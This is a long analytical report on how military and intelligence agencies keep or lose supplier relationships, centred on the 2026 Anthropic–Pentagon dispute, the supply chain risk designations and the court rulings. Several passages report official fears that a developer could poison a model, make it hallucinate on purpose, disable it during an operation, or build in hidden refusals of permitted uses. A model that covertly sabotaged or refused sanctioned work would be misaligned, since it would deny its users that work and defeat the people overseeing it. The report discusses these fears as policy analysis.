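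On 6 August the Guardian, with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft opened another review. On 25 September Smith, by then its president, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain services for a unit of the ministry. He cited the company's standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

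Microsoft therefore had the relevant rule in writing but no way to detect a breach. Smith explained that, because of its privacy commitments, the company had examined its own business records and not the customer's data. He also thanked the Guardian, which had in effect done the monitoring through sources who had information Microsoft could not access.

Once it had the evidence, Microsoft could act quickly because the services ran on its own computers. It cut off only particular services and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, which limited what both sides lost. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Europe within days of the first article and planned to store them with Amazon. If so, the sanction inconvenienced the unit somewhat, but the surveillance could continue elsewhere.

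### SpaceX and the US government

On 5 June 2025 President Trump and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, quarrelled in public over a budget bill. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. A few hours later, after a stranger on his social network advised him to cool off, Musk withdrew the threat.

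The contracts covered rockets, prices and schedules in detail, but they could not stop the president and the supplier's owner from bringing a political quarrel into them. If either man had carried out his threat, everyone would have known at once, and the injured side could probably have proved a breach in court, but a lawsuit would not have brought anyone back from the space station.

SpaceX and the government depended on each other too much for either to leave. SpaceX held government contracts worth about $22 billion, and the government relied on it to launch its astronauts and many of its military satellites. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed the contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. Trump said later that month that he did not want to destroy Musk's companies. By May 2026 SpaceX was on the Pentagon's list of AI suppliers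 for classified networks.

The quarrel still led NASA and Pentagon officials to urge SpaceX's competitors, within days, to speed up work on their own rockets and spacecraft, according to the Washington Post. When an alternative exists, the government has less to fear from a supplier's threat and less to lose by ending the relationship.

### Which conditions separate the cases?

The table compares the six partnerships on four conditions that might make an understanding last, and on how a breach would come to light.

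| Partnership | Long horizon? | Few substitutes? | Staff inside each other's organisations? | Agreement on purpose? | How would a breach show? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Lockheed | Yes, through repeat orders | Partly; rivals had designs | Yes | Yes | Test flights and costs | Lasted until the CIA gave up its aircraft |
| Government and AT&T at Sandia | Yes, through renewals | Partly; another company could manage it | Yes | Yes | Inspection of a laboratory the government owned | Lasted until AT&T left |
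| Pentagon and Google on Maven | No; 18 months | No | Not publicly known | Among managers, but not among many engineers | No breach; staff learned of the work from the press | Google let the contract lapse |
| NSA and internet companies | Yes | Yes, for the data | Little | No | A leak | Companies encrypted data but still obeyed orders |
| Israeli unit and Microsoft | Yes | No | Reportedly some joint security work | No | Press reports | Microsoft cut off some services |
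| US government and SpaceX | Yes | Yes | Some; NASA engineers work closely with the company | Yes | Immediately and in public | Both sides backed down |

The expected length of the relationship distinguishes Maven from the other cases but explains little else about them. In the NSA and Microsoft cases, the relationship broke down even though both sides expected to deal with each other for years.

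Having few substitutes explains the SpaceX case best. It kept both sides in the relationship when they most wanted to leave. The lasting partnerships depended less on this. The CIA could turn to rival aircraft makers, and competition for the next order was probably one reason Lockheed protected its reputation.

Exchanging staff seems more useful, but its value depends on what the staff can see. A CIA engineer in Lockheed's factory could watch the work Lockheed had promised. The Guardian reported that Microsoft engineers had helped Unit 8200 secure its part of the cloud, which they could do without knowing what the unit kept there. Cleared engineers from an AI developer may likewise sit beside military analysts but see only a small part of how the agency uses the model.

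Agreement on purpose best matches the outcomes. Both lasting partnerships had it, and so did the one that recovered within weeks. But this is easy to say in hindsight, because a partnership that survives will look like one whose members agreed. The agreement also has to include the people who do the work. Sandia's employees knew they were joining a weapons laboratory. Secrecy kept most Lockheed employees from forming any view of the U-2, whereas Google's engineers learned about Maven while they could still object.

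The cases also differ in whose promise was at stake, which may matter more for AI. Lockheed promised a good aircraft and AT&T promised good management, and neither tried to restrict what the government did with the planes or the bombs. Their successes therefore show that a supplier can keep loosely written promises to an agency, but they provide almost no evidence that an agency will keep a promise to limit its own use of a product, which a developer's red lines require. In the NSA and Microsoft cases, the supplier did expect such restraint, but the customer did not show it, and journalists discovered the problem.

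### The limits of six cases

That last pattern may exaggerate how often agencies break such promises. An agency that respects a limit for 20 years produces no leaks or headlines, so it gets left out of lists like this one. The two success stories are biased the other way, because they come largely from histories that the CIA and Sandia produced about themselves.

Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions that tend to occur together. Both lasting partnerships began early in the Cold War, when officials and executives broadly agreed about the enemy and the CIA could spend money with little outside scrutiny. We cannot tell from these two how much the shared enemy contributed and how much the exchange of staff did. Statistical studies of many contracts can answer some of these questions better, although they cover more ordinary purchases.

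Even a reliable lesson from the U-2 would need adjusting for a general-purpose model. The U-2 was built to fly over the Soviet Union, and it could do little except carry cameras and sensors to a great height. Yet the CIA gradually found new uses for it in the United States. Between 1968 and 1974, its U-2s photographed American farmland and nuclear test sites to try out film intended for similar places in the Soviet Union. They also recorded an oil leak off California, the snow in the Sierra Nevada and the damage from a Los Angeles earthquake. These uses seem harmless, and the CIA did not need Lockheed's permission for them. A language model has many more possible uses than a U-2, so a contract based on today's uses will probably become outdated much faster.

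The CIA could also leave the design to Lockheed because the result was easy to measure. An agency has no similar way to check that a model will give sound answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Specifying performance instead of method, which worked well for the U-2, is therefore harder for AI, though it may suit narrow tasks such as translation.

The CIA could fly Lockheed's planes for years after the last one was delivered, but an AI model falls behind its rivals within months. An agency therefore soon needs a new model, which gives the developer another chance to refuse. The fast pace of AI development also makes the developer easier to replace. Lockheed and Convair spent well over a year designing a successor to the U-2 before the CIA chose between them, and the winning design first flew more than two years after that. The Pentagon moved most of its classified systems off Anthropic's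 models in roughly half a year.

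## Why did the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon break down?

Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together for about two years under the two limits they fell out over in 2026. The fullest account of the dispute is the August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on emails, sworn statements and the government's file. The court ruled for Anthropic and took much of its account of the technology from the company's witnesses, but the government did not dispute most of the facts.

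### A supplier in good standing

The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA, the civilian purchasing agency, authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. The $200 million prototype agreement followed in July. In August GSA agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government.

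Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, testified that government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. The Pentagon's file contains no sign that anyone there considered the company a supply chain risk before late February 2026. Both limits were in force throughout, so the officials who cleared Anthropic evidently didn't regard them as a danger.

### The demand and the emails

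The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January memo made such a clause compulsory for every supplier some months later.

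By the Pentagon's account, a meeting with Anthropic's leaders on 4 December went badly. Emil Michael says they made the disputed remark about phoning for exceptions there. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes what may be the same conversation. Someone asked Dario Amodei about a hypothetical in which hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them, and his answer outraged Michael. By late February, the two sides were giving "starkly different accounts" of a discussion of this kind, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

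Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later denied under oath that anybody at the company had asked for a role in approving operations. Dear Hueman's *Issue #30* (2026), a newsletter, quotes her as saying that this happened "at no time during negotiations". Michael and Heck could both be sincere. Anthropic may have thought that offering to grant exceptions by telephone made its rule more flexible, and the court described the offer in roughly those terms. An official imagining missiles already in the air would take the same offer as a request to be consulted first. The two sides had never been through an emergency in which the limits mattered, and the first hypothetical one showed that they had different ideas of how the limits would work, a problem Gibbons and Henderson would recognise.

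Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness in December slowed the talks and that Michael wrote again on 14 January. Amodei replied the next day, explaining the proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". A month later Amodei thought that some of Anthropic's intent had got "lost in the back and forth on legal language" (quoted in Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

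The public argument was less polite than the emails. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". On 15 February a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the Pentagon was considering ending the relationship. Amodei and Michael wrote to each other about the "noise", and Amodei complained about what senior officials were saying in public. Each side seems to have concluded that the other was using the press to negotiate.

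### From the ultimatum to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February. By Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude its products from national security systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

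An official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Fortune reported that Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The threats were still compatible as bargaining moves, since both gave Anthropic a reason not to refuse, even though they contradicted each other as descriptions of the company.

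The Pentagon sent what it called its final offer on the night of 25 February. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026), Amodei said the offer made "virtually no progress" on the two limits and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Michael publicly called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex".

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The same day, Trump authorised strikes on Iran that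 the military had planned with Claude's help, according to *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026).

Several agencies obeyed within hours. The State Department gave instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

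### The memo and the email of 4 March

Michael set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo on Monday 2 March, after Hegseth had announced it. The memo is the only analysis behind the decision. Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating with the supplier. Michael later said that his office had taken over assessments of AI in a reorganisation.

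According to the memo, the risk grew during the talks as Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law and then asked for an approval role in operations. The memo says Anthropic then used the negotiations for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that its leaders finally questioned how the military was using Claude during active operations. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a battle if it thought somebody had crossed a red line. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. According to Anthropic's appeal brief, the company received a letter about it the next day but not the formal determination until 19 March.

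On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language. He thanked Amodei for answering quickly and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He hoped the draft would work because he was "running out of time".

The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to staff on the night of the ban. In it he called OpenAI's new arrangement with the Pentagon "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "straight up lies". He also said that the administration disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump. Fortune reported that Amodei apologised for the memo. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, described direct talks between Amodei and Michael that week as a last-ditch attempt at a compromise. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The leak can't have helped, but without a signed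 agreement the Pentagon would probably have gone ahead with the removal anyway.

The court saw the "very close" email as evidence that the memo's fears were a pretext. More generously, Michael may have seen the designation as pressure that the Pentagon could lift once Anthropic signed. But even on that reading, he was ready to keep Claude in military systems two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

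### What the Pentagon feared

The Pentagon's case is better than the memo, and it begins with the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable the company had become. In the same Fortune article, Michael acknowledges that Anthropic was "deeply embedded", partly because its rivals had been slower to place engineers with customers. He worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for instance by training it to hallucinate on purpose.

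In the repeated game, a party with a poor fallback has more reason to keep its promises, but it is also more vulnerable if its partner demands more. A customer with a single supplier may therefore want to end that dependence before anything goes wrong. Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic".

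Fear of a supplier's veto is also reasonable, even when the supplier can't shut the system off. A written limit gives the company grounds to object in the middle of a war and gives the integrator's lawyers a reason to hesitate. Unlike elected leaders, Amodei does not answer to voters for how the country fights. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

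The story of the executive who questioned an operation seems to have worried officials a good deal. Michael said the executive, whom he did not name, had commented to a contractor that supplies operational software. Michael considered the use clearly within the terms Anthropic had agreed with the prime contractor. If a company questions a use its policy allows, a commander may well wonder how it will respond to one that is less clearly allowed.

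But the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. An agency should want its suppliers to ask whether a model is up to a task. If the Pentagon treats that question as disloyalty, it will probably hear fewer warnings from the companies that remain.

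Michael's technical argument changed as the lawsuit went on. On 17 March he swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Three days later, Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company could not reach a deployed model. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael discussed only the danger of a future update. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that whether Anthropic had real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lawfare summarises the remaining fear as "undisclosed guardrails" that would enforce the company's private view of morality.

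That fear is harder to dismiss, because developers do train models to refuse some requests, and a test can only cover situations that the testers think of. A hidden refusal would enforce a red line without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Yet the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it, and its lawyers offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that the same danger exists with every other developer's model.

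### Why Anthropic kept the two limits

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. In his statement of 26 February, as quoted by Fortune, Amodei wrote that frontier models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lack the judgement of trained troops. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble location records, browsing histories and social connections into a comprehensive picture of any American's life. Each record may be harmless by itself, but the law deals poorly with the combination.

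A developer knows more than its customer about when its model fails, so Anthropic had some authority on reliability. The reliability argument also suggests a limit that could lapse as models improve. Anthropic had no special authority on how much the government should be allowed to learn about its citizens, which is a public question. Amodei's emails to Michael stressed how the models behave, while the January essay warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". An official who read both might have suspected that the engineering argument was cover for a political one, although Anthropic made the political argument openly when it said in court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

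Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one. These offers are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's accusation, in a post on 27 February, that the company was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, because a supplier that hoped to exploit a customer's dependence would not help it leave. Such an offer requires little of the supplier until the customer accepts it, so it is limited evidence, but the Pentagon could have tested it by accepting. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead invoked a rarely used statute.

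### A limit on uses that nobody planned

According to NTD, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If so, the two sides disagreed about whether to write those limits into the contract or rely on the Pentagon's assurance. Banning something the Pentagon would never do should have had no downside for it, and it is not obvious why Anthropic needed the clause if it believed the assurance.

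The relationship broke down partly because the two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance". An official could sincerely deny any plan for it and still want to analyse third-party data on Americans, which thezvi says the Pentagon wanted to do. Anthropic would have been trusting an assurance that did not cover the case it cared about.

Assurances also expire sooner than contracts, because they depend on the officials who give them. With a written limit, officers and integrators would have known the rule, and an insider who saw someone break it would have recognized the breach, although the limit would not have helped Anthropic detect one directly. But written terms gave the company less security than it might have hoped, since the Pentagon had accepted both limits in writing for two years before demanding that Anthropic remove them.

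The freedom to do something can be valuable to the Pentagon even if nobody plans to do it. In the earlier invented example, the agency gets 4 in each period when it respects the limit and 12 when it breaks the limit in a war. Suppose it thinks such a war has a 10 per cent chance in any period. Freedom from the limit is then worth an average of 0.8 a period, which is far too little to justify losing a supplier worth 4 if there is no other. But a rival that sets no limits, and whose model is worth only 3.3 in ordinary use, would bring the agency 4.1 on average, so the agency would do slightly better to switch.

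The sum leaves out the cost of switching and any effect on other suppliers. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the classified networks in February, so the cost of switching was high then. The effect on other suppliers may have mattered more. Michael was negotiating with several developers and said he wanted "to give them all the same exact terms". An exception for Anthropic would have given the others a reason to ask for their own.

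### Which explanation fits?

The simplest account, which has good evidence behind it, is that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about a contract term and the Pentagon ended the relationship. Both sides knew from the autumn exactly which two restrictions were in dispute. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit appeals court named Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the supply-chain risk designation (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The Pentagon also made the same demand of Anthropic's competitors, so it is unlikely that officials invented the clause to get rid of one company.

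An ordinary disagreement would have ended less drastically, though. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude and accepted Amodei's offer of help. A dispute over two military uses did not require the Treasury to delete the software, or an army boot supplier to stop using Claude for its accounts.

Political retaliation explains those measures much better. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public, and the ban came the day after Amodei's statement. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Before the ban, Fortune suggested that Trump adviser David Sacks and others in the administration might hope Hegseth would carry out the threat. The court concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit later upheld a separate designation and found no constitutional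 violation, so judges have not agreed on this.

The government argued that it would have judged the risk to be the same if Anthropic had refused in private. This claim is hard to test, because no other developer refused, publicly or privately. A private refusal would probably still have lost Anthropic the Pentagon's business, but it seems much less likely to have led to a boycott announced on social media before anyone had written down the reasons. Still, retaliation can't explain how the dispute began. The same administration gave Anthropic its prototype agreement in July 2025, when the company had already been publicly advocating AI safety for years.

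Viewed as a relational contract, the understanding between Anthropic and the Pentagon had no agreed way to handle the Pentagon's wish to replace the old terms. The ruling mentions no accusation by either side that the other had broken the usage policy. Anthropic knew of no red line that the Pentagon had crossed, and Michael complained only that an executive had asked about a permitted use. So the relationship did not break down because one side gave in to the temptation to break a promise, as in the repeated game.

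The theory helps explain some of what followed. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic should have made it cautious, and for a while it seems to have done so, since one official said "we need them now". But the usual model assumes that cooperation stops when either side ends the relationship. Anthropic could not switch off the deployed models, and the government ordered it to keep supplying them for up to six months. The Pentagon could therefore break with Anthropic at the start of a war and keep using its models while it found replacements. If the Pentagon had stood to lose the models immediately, Hegseth would have had a much stronger reason to compromise.

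Resentment also contributed to the breakdown. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, so Anthropic could feel entitled to keep them. Hegseth compared the company with "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns, and felt entitled to the same from Anthropic. Hart and Moore's theory predicts resentment when two parties measure a deal against different reference points. Once there was resentment, small incidents such as the executive's comment looked like warnings. The theory does less to explain penalties on this scale, which go far beyond shading.

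Officials' statements most often suggest that the dispute was over who decides. Trump objected to a company that would "dictate" how the military fights, Hegseth objected to a veto, and Parnell made the same objection about operational decisions. Constantin (2026) also reads the emails this way in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*. A dispute over authority would explain why the Pentagon fought so hard for a freedom it said it would not use. It also fits the fact that the Pentagon rejected a restriction set by Anthropic but accepted OpenAI's limits, which relied on the government's own laws and policies.

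This explanation also has a weakness. If the principle had been absolute, Michael could not have been "very close" to a deal on 4 March unless Anthropic was about to give in, and nothing in Amodei's conduct suggests that it was. The negotiators could probably have found wording that let each side claim the authority it wanted. On balance, the best explanation for the failure of the talks is the contest over who decides, and the best explanation for the government punishing Anthropic, instead of just ending the relationship, is anger at the company's public defiance.

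### Mythos and the rest of the government

Six weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, officials were discussing how to use its newest model. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which makes its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April Amodei held discussions with senior White House officials that Anthropic called "productive and constructive".

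The court also cites press reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, was drawing up procedures for agencies to use Mythos. NASA and the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy it. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while others were removing one.

The agencies could do this partly because the district court had suspended the bans on 26 March. But the order did not oblige anyone to work with Anthropic, so they must also have wanted to. Defending software against hackers involves neither autonomous weapons nor surveillance of Americans, so the disputed clause hardly mattered. An agency that declined a free and unusually capable tool would have left its systems less protected. Most of the people in these discussions had also not been involved in the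 winter's arguments with Amodei. A developer's understanding with the government is a collection of understandings with different offices, and a quarrel with one office need not end the others.

The court reasoned that a government that truly feared sabotage by a company would not invite that company to help with critical software. This is persuasive up to a point, but an agency could consistently trust a company's model to look for bugs, where engineers can check each finding, and not to select targets, where a hidden fault might kill somebody. However, a saboteur with access to the weaknesses of critical systems could do enormous harm, and the government did not explain to the court how the two uses differed.

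### Relations by late 2026

The Pentagon has not changed its position. In early September, a week after losing in the district court, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. A few days later he told Vincent and other reporters that moving away from the company had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had good reason to praise the replacements, since all of the Maven work had moved months earlier and he expected the remaining classified systems to follow by the end of September.

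The D.C. Circuit upheld the separate designation on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then GSA had expanded its own agreement with the company.

Anthropic's return to the Pentagon would now be harder to negotiate than a compromise would have been in February. Michael wants several models in use at once, so in principle he would welcome another supplier. But the Pentagon no longer needs Claude in particular, and several developers have accepted its clause. Anthropic would have to ask for an exception that its competitors did without, and the officials it would be asking have told two courts that they cannot trust the company.

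## Can the law hold the government to its side?

Anthropic won one lawsuit against the government in August 2026 and lost another in September, and neither ruling required the Pentagon to use Claude again. Under American contract law, suppliers have a reasonable chance of getting paid for work they have done, but very little power to make an agency continue a relationship or respect a limit on how it uses a product.

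### Ending a contract for convenience

Under ordinary procurement rules, a "termination for convenience" clause lets the government end a contract whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The practice spread after the First World War, when the government had contracts for weapons it no longer needed.

Suppose a developer signs a fixed-price contract for $100 million and expects to spend $80 million. The agency ends the contract after a quarter of the work, which has cost the developer $20 million. The developer can recover the $20 million, a reasonable profit on the finished quarter (perhaps $5 million) and the cost of closing the project. It cannot recover the $15 million of profit it expected from the rest. A private customer that walked away without a clause allowing it to do so would normally owe that $15 million too.

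Courts can reject a termination made in bad faith, but they presume that officials acted in good faith and require clear and convincing evidence that they didn't. Even a supplier that proves its case usually wins money but does not get the contract back. An agency can also let a contract expire, which normally gives the supplier no grounds to sue.

### Perform first, claim later

When the two sides disagree about their obligations under a contract, the standard disputes clause requires the supplier to keep working while they argue. The supplier sends a claim to the contracting officer, the agency official who manages the contract. If the officer rejects it, the supplier can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and a large case may take years. A supplier that stops work in the meantime risks a termination for default. The government may then refuse to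 pay for unfinished work, demand its advances back and charge the supplier for the extra cost of a replacement.

This procedure works reasonably well for disputes about who should pay for extra testing, but badly for disputes about a red line. Suppose a contract clearly forbids an agency to track Americans with a model, and the developer can prove that the agency did it anyway. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages, but it generally can't order an agency to keep its promise, and other federal courts usually refuse to do so in contract cases.

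The developer would therefore have to put a dollar figure on its losses from the breach. It might cite engineers who resigned or customers who left. But most of the harm would fall on the people whose movements the agency tracked, who are not parties to the contract. So even if the developer can verify a breach, a court may award it little in damages.

The 2025 prototype awards are other transaction agreements, so these rules apply only if the parties wrote them in. Without a disputes clause, a developer could still argue that the agreement is a contract and sue for damages, but judges have had few chances to decide how such claims should work. The duty to keep working during a dispute is also not automatic, so a developer with enough bargaining power could reserve a right to suspend service. A developer that accepted the Pentagon's draft without much negotiation might have neither that right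 nor a clear route to court.

### Compelling a supplier to deliver

A supplier that cannot sue effectively might still threaten to leave. The Defense Production Act of 1950 weakens that threat by letting the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses can face a fine, and its managers up to a year in prison. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to have its orders for parts and materials filled first.

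It is uncertain whether the act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits. The regulations let a company reject an order if the customer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale", or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that Anthropic already varied its policy between customers, and that officials can override the exceptions. Ordering a company to deliver an existing model also seems easier to justify than ordering it to train a new one. No court has had to decide the question, because Hegseth did not carry out his February threat.

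The government has since limited another form of self-help. A presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The rule could matter most to a developer that runs its own model in the cloud, as OpenAI says it does, because the developer has much less control over the service if it needs the government's permission to switch it off.

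A power to compel supply protects the agency from losing a model during a war, which it has good reason to fear. But it also weakens informal promises, as a good formal contract does, because the agency then has less to lose by breaking them.

### The A-12 and the secrets that no court could hear

Secrecy can defeat even a claim for money. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers. The work ran late, and the companies told the Navy that finishing it would cost far more than the agreed price. In January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion in payments.

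The companies sued. They argued that the government knew from earlier stealth aircraft how difficult such planes were to build and had withheld information it was obliged to share. If they were right, the default was excusable and the government owed them about $1.2 billion more. A court would have had to examine what the government knew about stealth to decide whether they were right. The Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when revealing it would endanger national security.

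A trial judge first awarded the companies the $1.2 billion. Later rulings instead upheld the default, although no court had been able to hear the companies' main defence. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected both outcomes. It held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding a plausible defence, the court should leave the parties where they stood on the day they sued. Under that rule the companies would keep the $1.35 billion and receive none of the $1.2 billion. The Court reasoned that both sides must have accepted the risk that secrecy would keep such a dispute out of court.

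The lower courts still had to decide whether the companies' defence was plausible enough for the rule to apply. The parties settled in January 2014, 23 years after the cancellation. General Dynamics and Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas, gave the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million.

The Court drew on *Totten v. United States* (1876), a much older case about a spy. William Lloyd's estate claimed that President Lincoln had promised Lloyd $200 a month to report on the Confederate army, and that the government had paid only his expenses. The Court refused to hear the claim because a lawsuit would expose a service that both sides had agreed to keep secret. A spy in Lloyd's position can rely for payment only on the government's wish to recruit more spies.

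A developer with a model on a classified network is better placed than Lloyd, because its contract is public knowledge and a court could probably hear a claim over an unpaid invoice. But to prove that an agency had crossed a red line, the developer would need to show what analysts asked the model and why. If the government invoked the state secrets privilege, the case would probably fail, and each side would keep what it had already gained, whether information or payments.

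Leaving the parties where they stand favours whichever side is ahead when cooperation stops. A supplier can partly protect itself by asking for small, frequent payments, so that the agency never owes it much. A payment schedule can't protect the developer if the agency breaks a promise about how it will use a model, because the agency can't give back what it has learned about somebody. The developer has to rely on the agency's wish to keep working with it. Secrecy weakens this protection too, because other suppliers seldom hear of a breach and so have no reason to treat the agency more warily.

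### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

A supply chain risk designation can cost a supplier far more than losing one agency contract, because it also affects the supplier's sales through other contractors. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
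| Who may pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Must the supplier have notice first? | The statute does not require it | Yes, unless the agency head finds an urgent security need |
| Who heard Anthropic's challenge? | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear one |
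| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### The August ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the § 3252 designation together with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. By then the government's only argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company.

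Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. If distrust were enough, the Pentagon could use the label on any supplier it found arrogant or difficult. Hegseth had also declared that milder measures were unavailable, but he had not shown that anyone had considered one. The obvious alternative was to remove Claude through normal procurement, with the help Anthropic had offered. The government did not try to defend the order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

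On the constitutional claims, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. If Anthropic had been given notice, it could have explained at once that it had no way to disable Claude during a battle.

The government's lawyers said that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model regardless of its rights under the contract. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by signing on 27 February, although Hegseth's ultimatum had implied that it could. The government's argument should worry suppliers that are inclined to give in, because a threat gives them a reason to comply only if complying will prevent the penalty.

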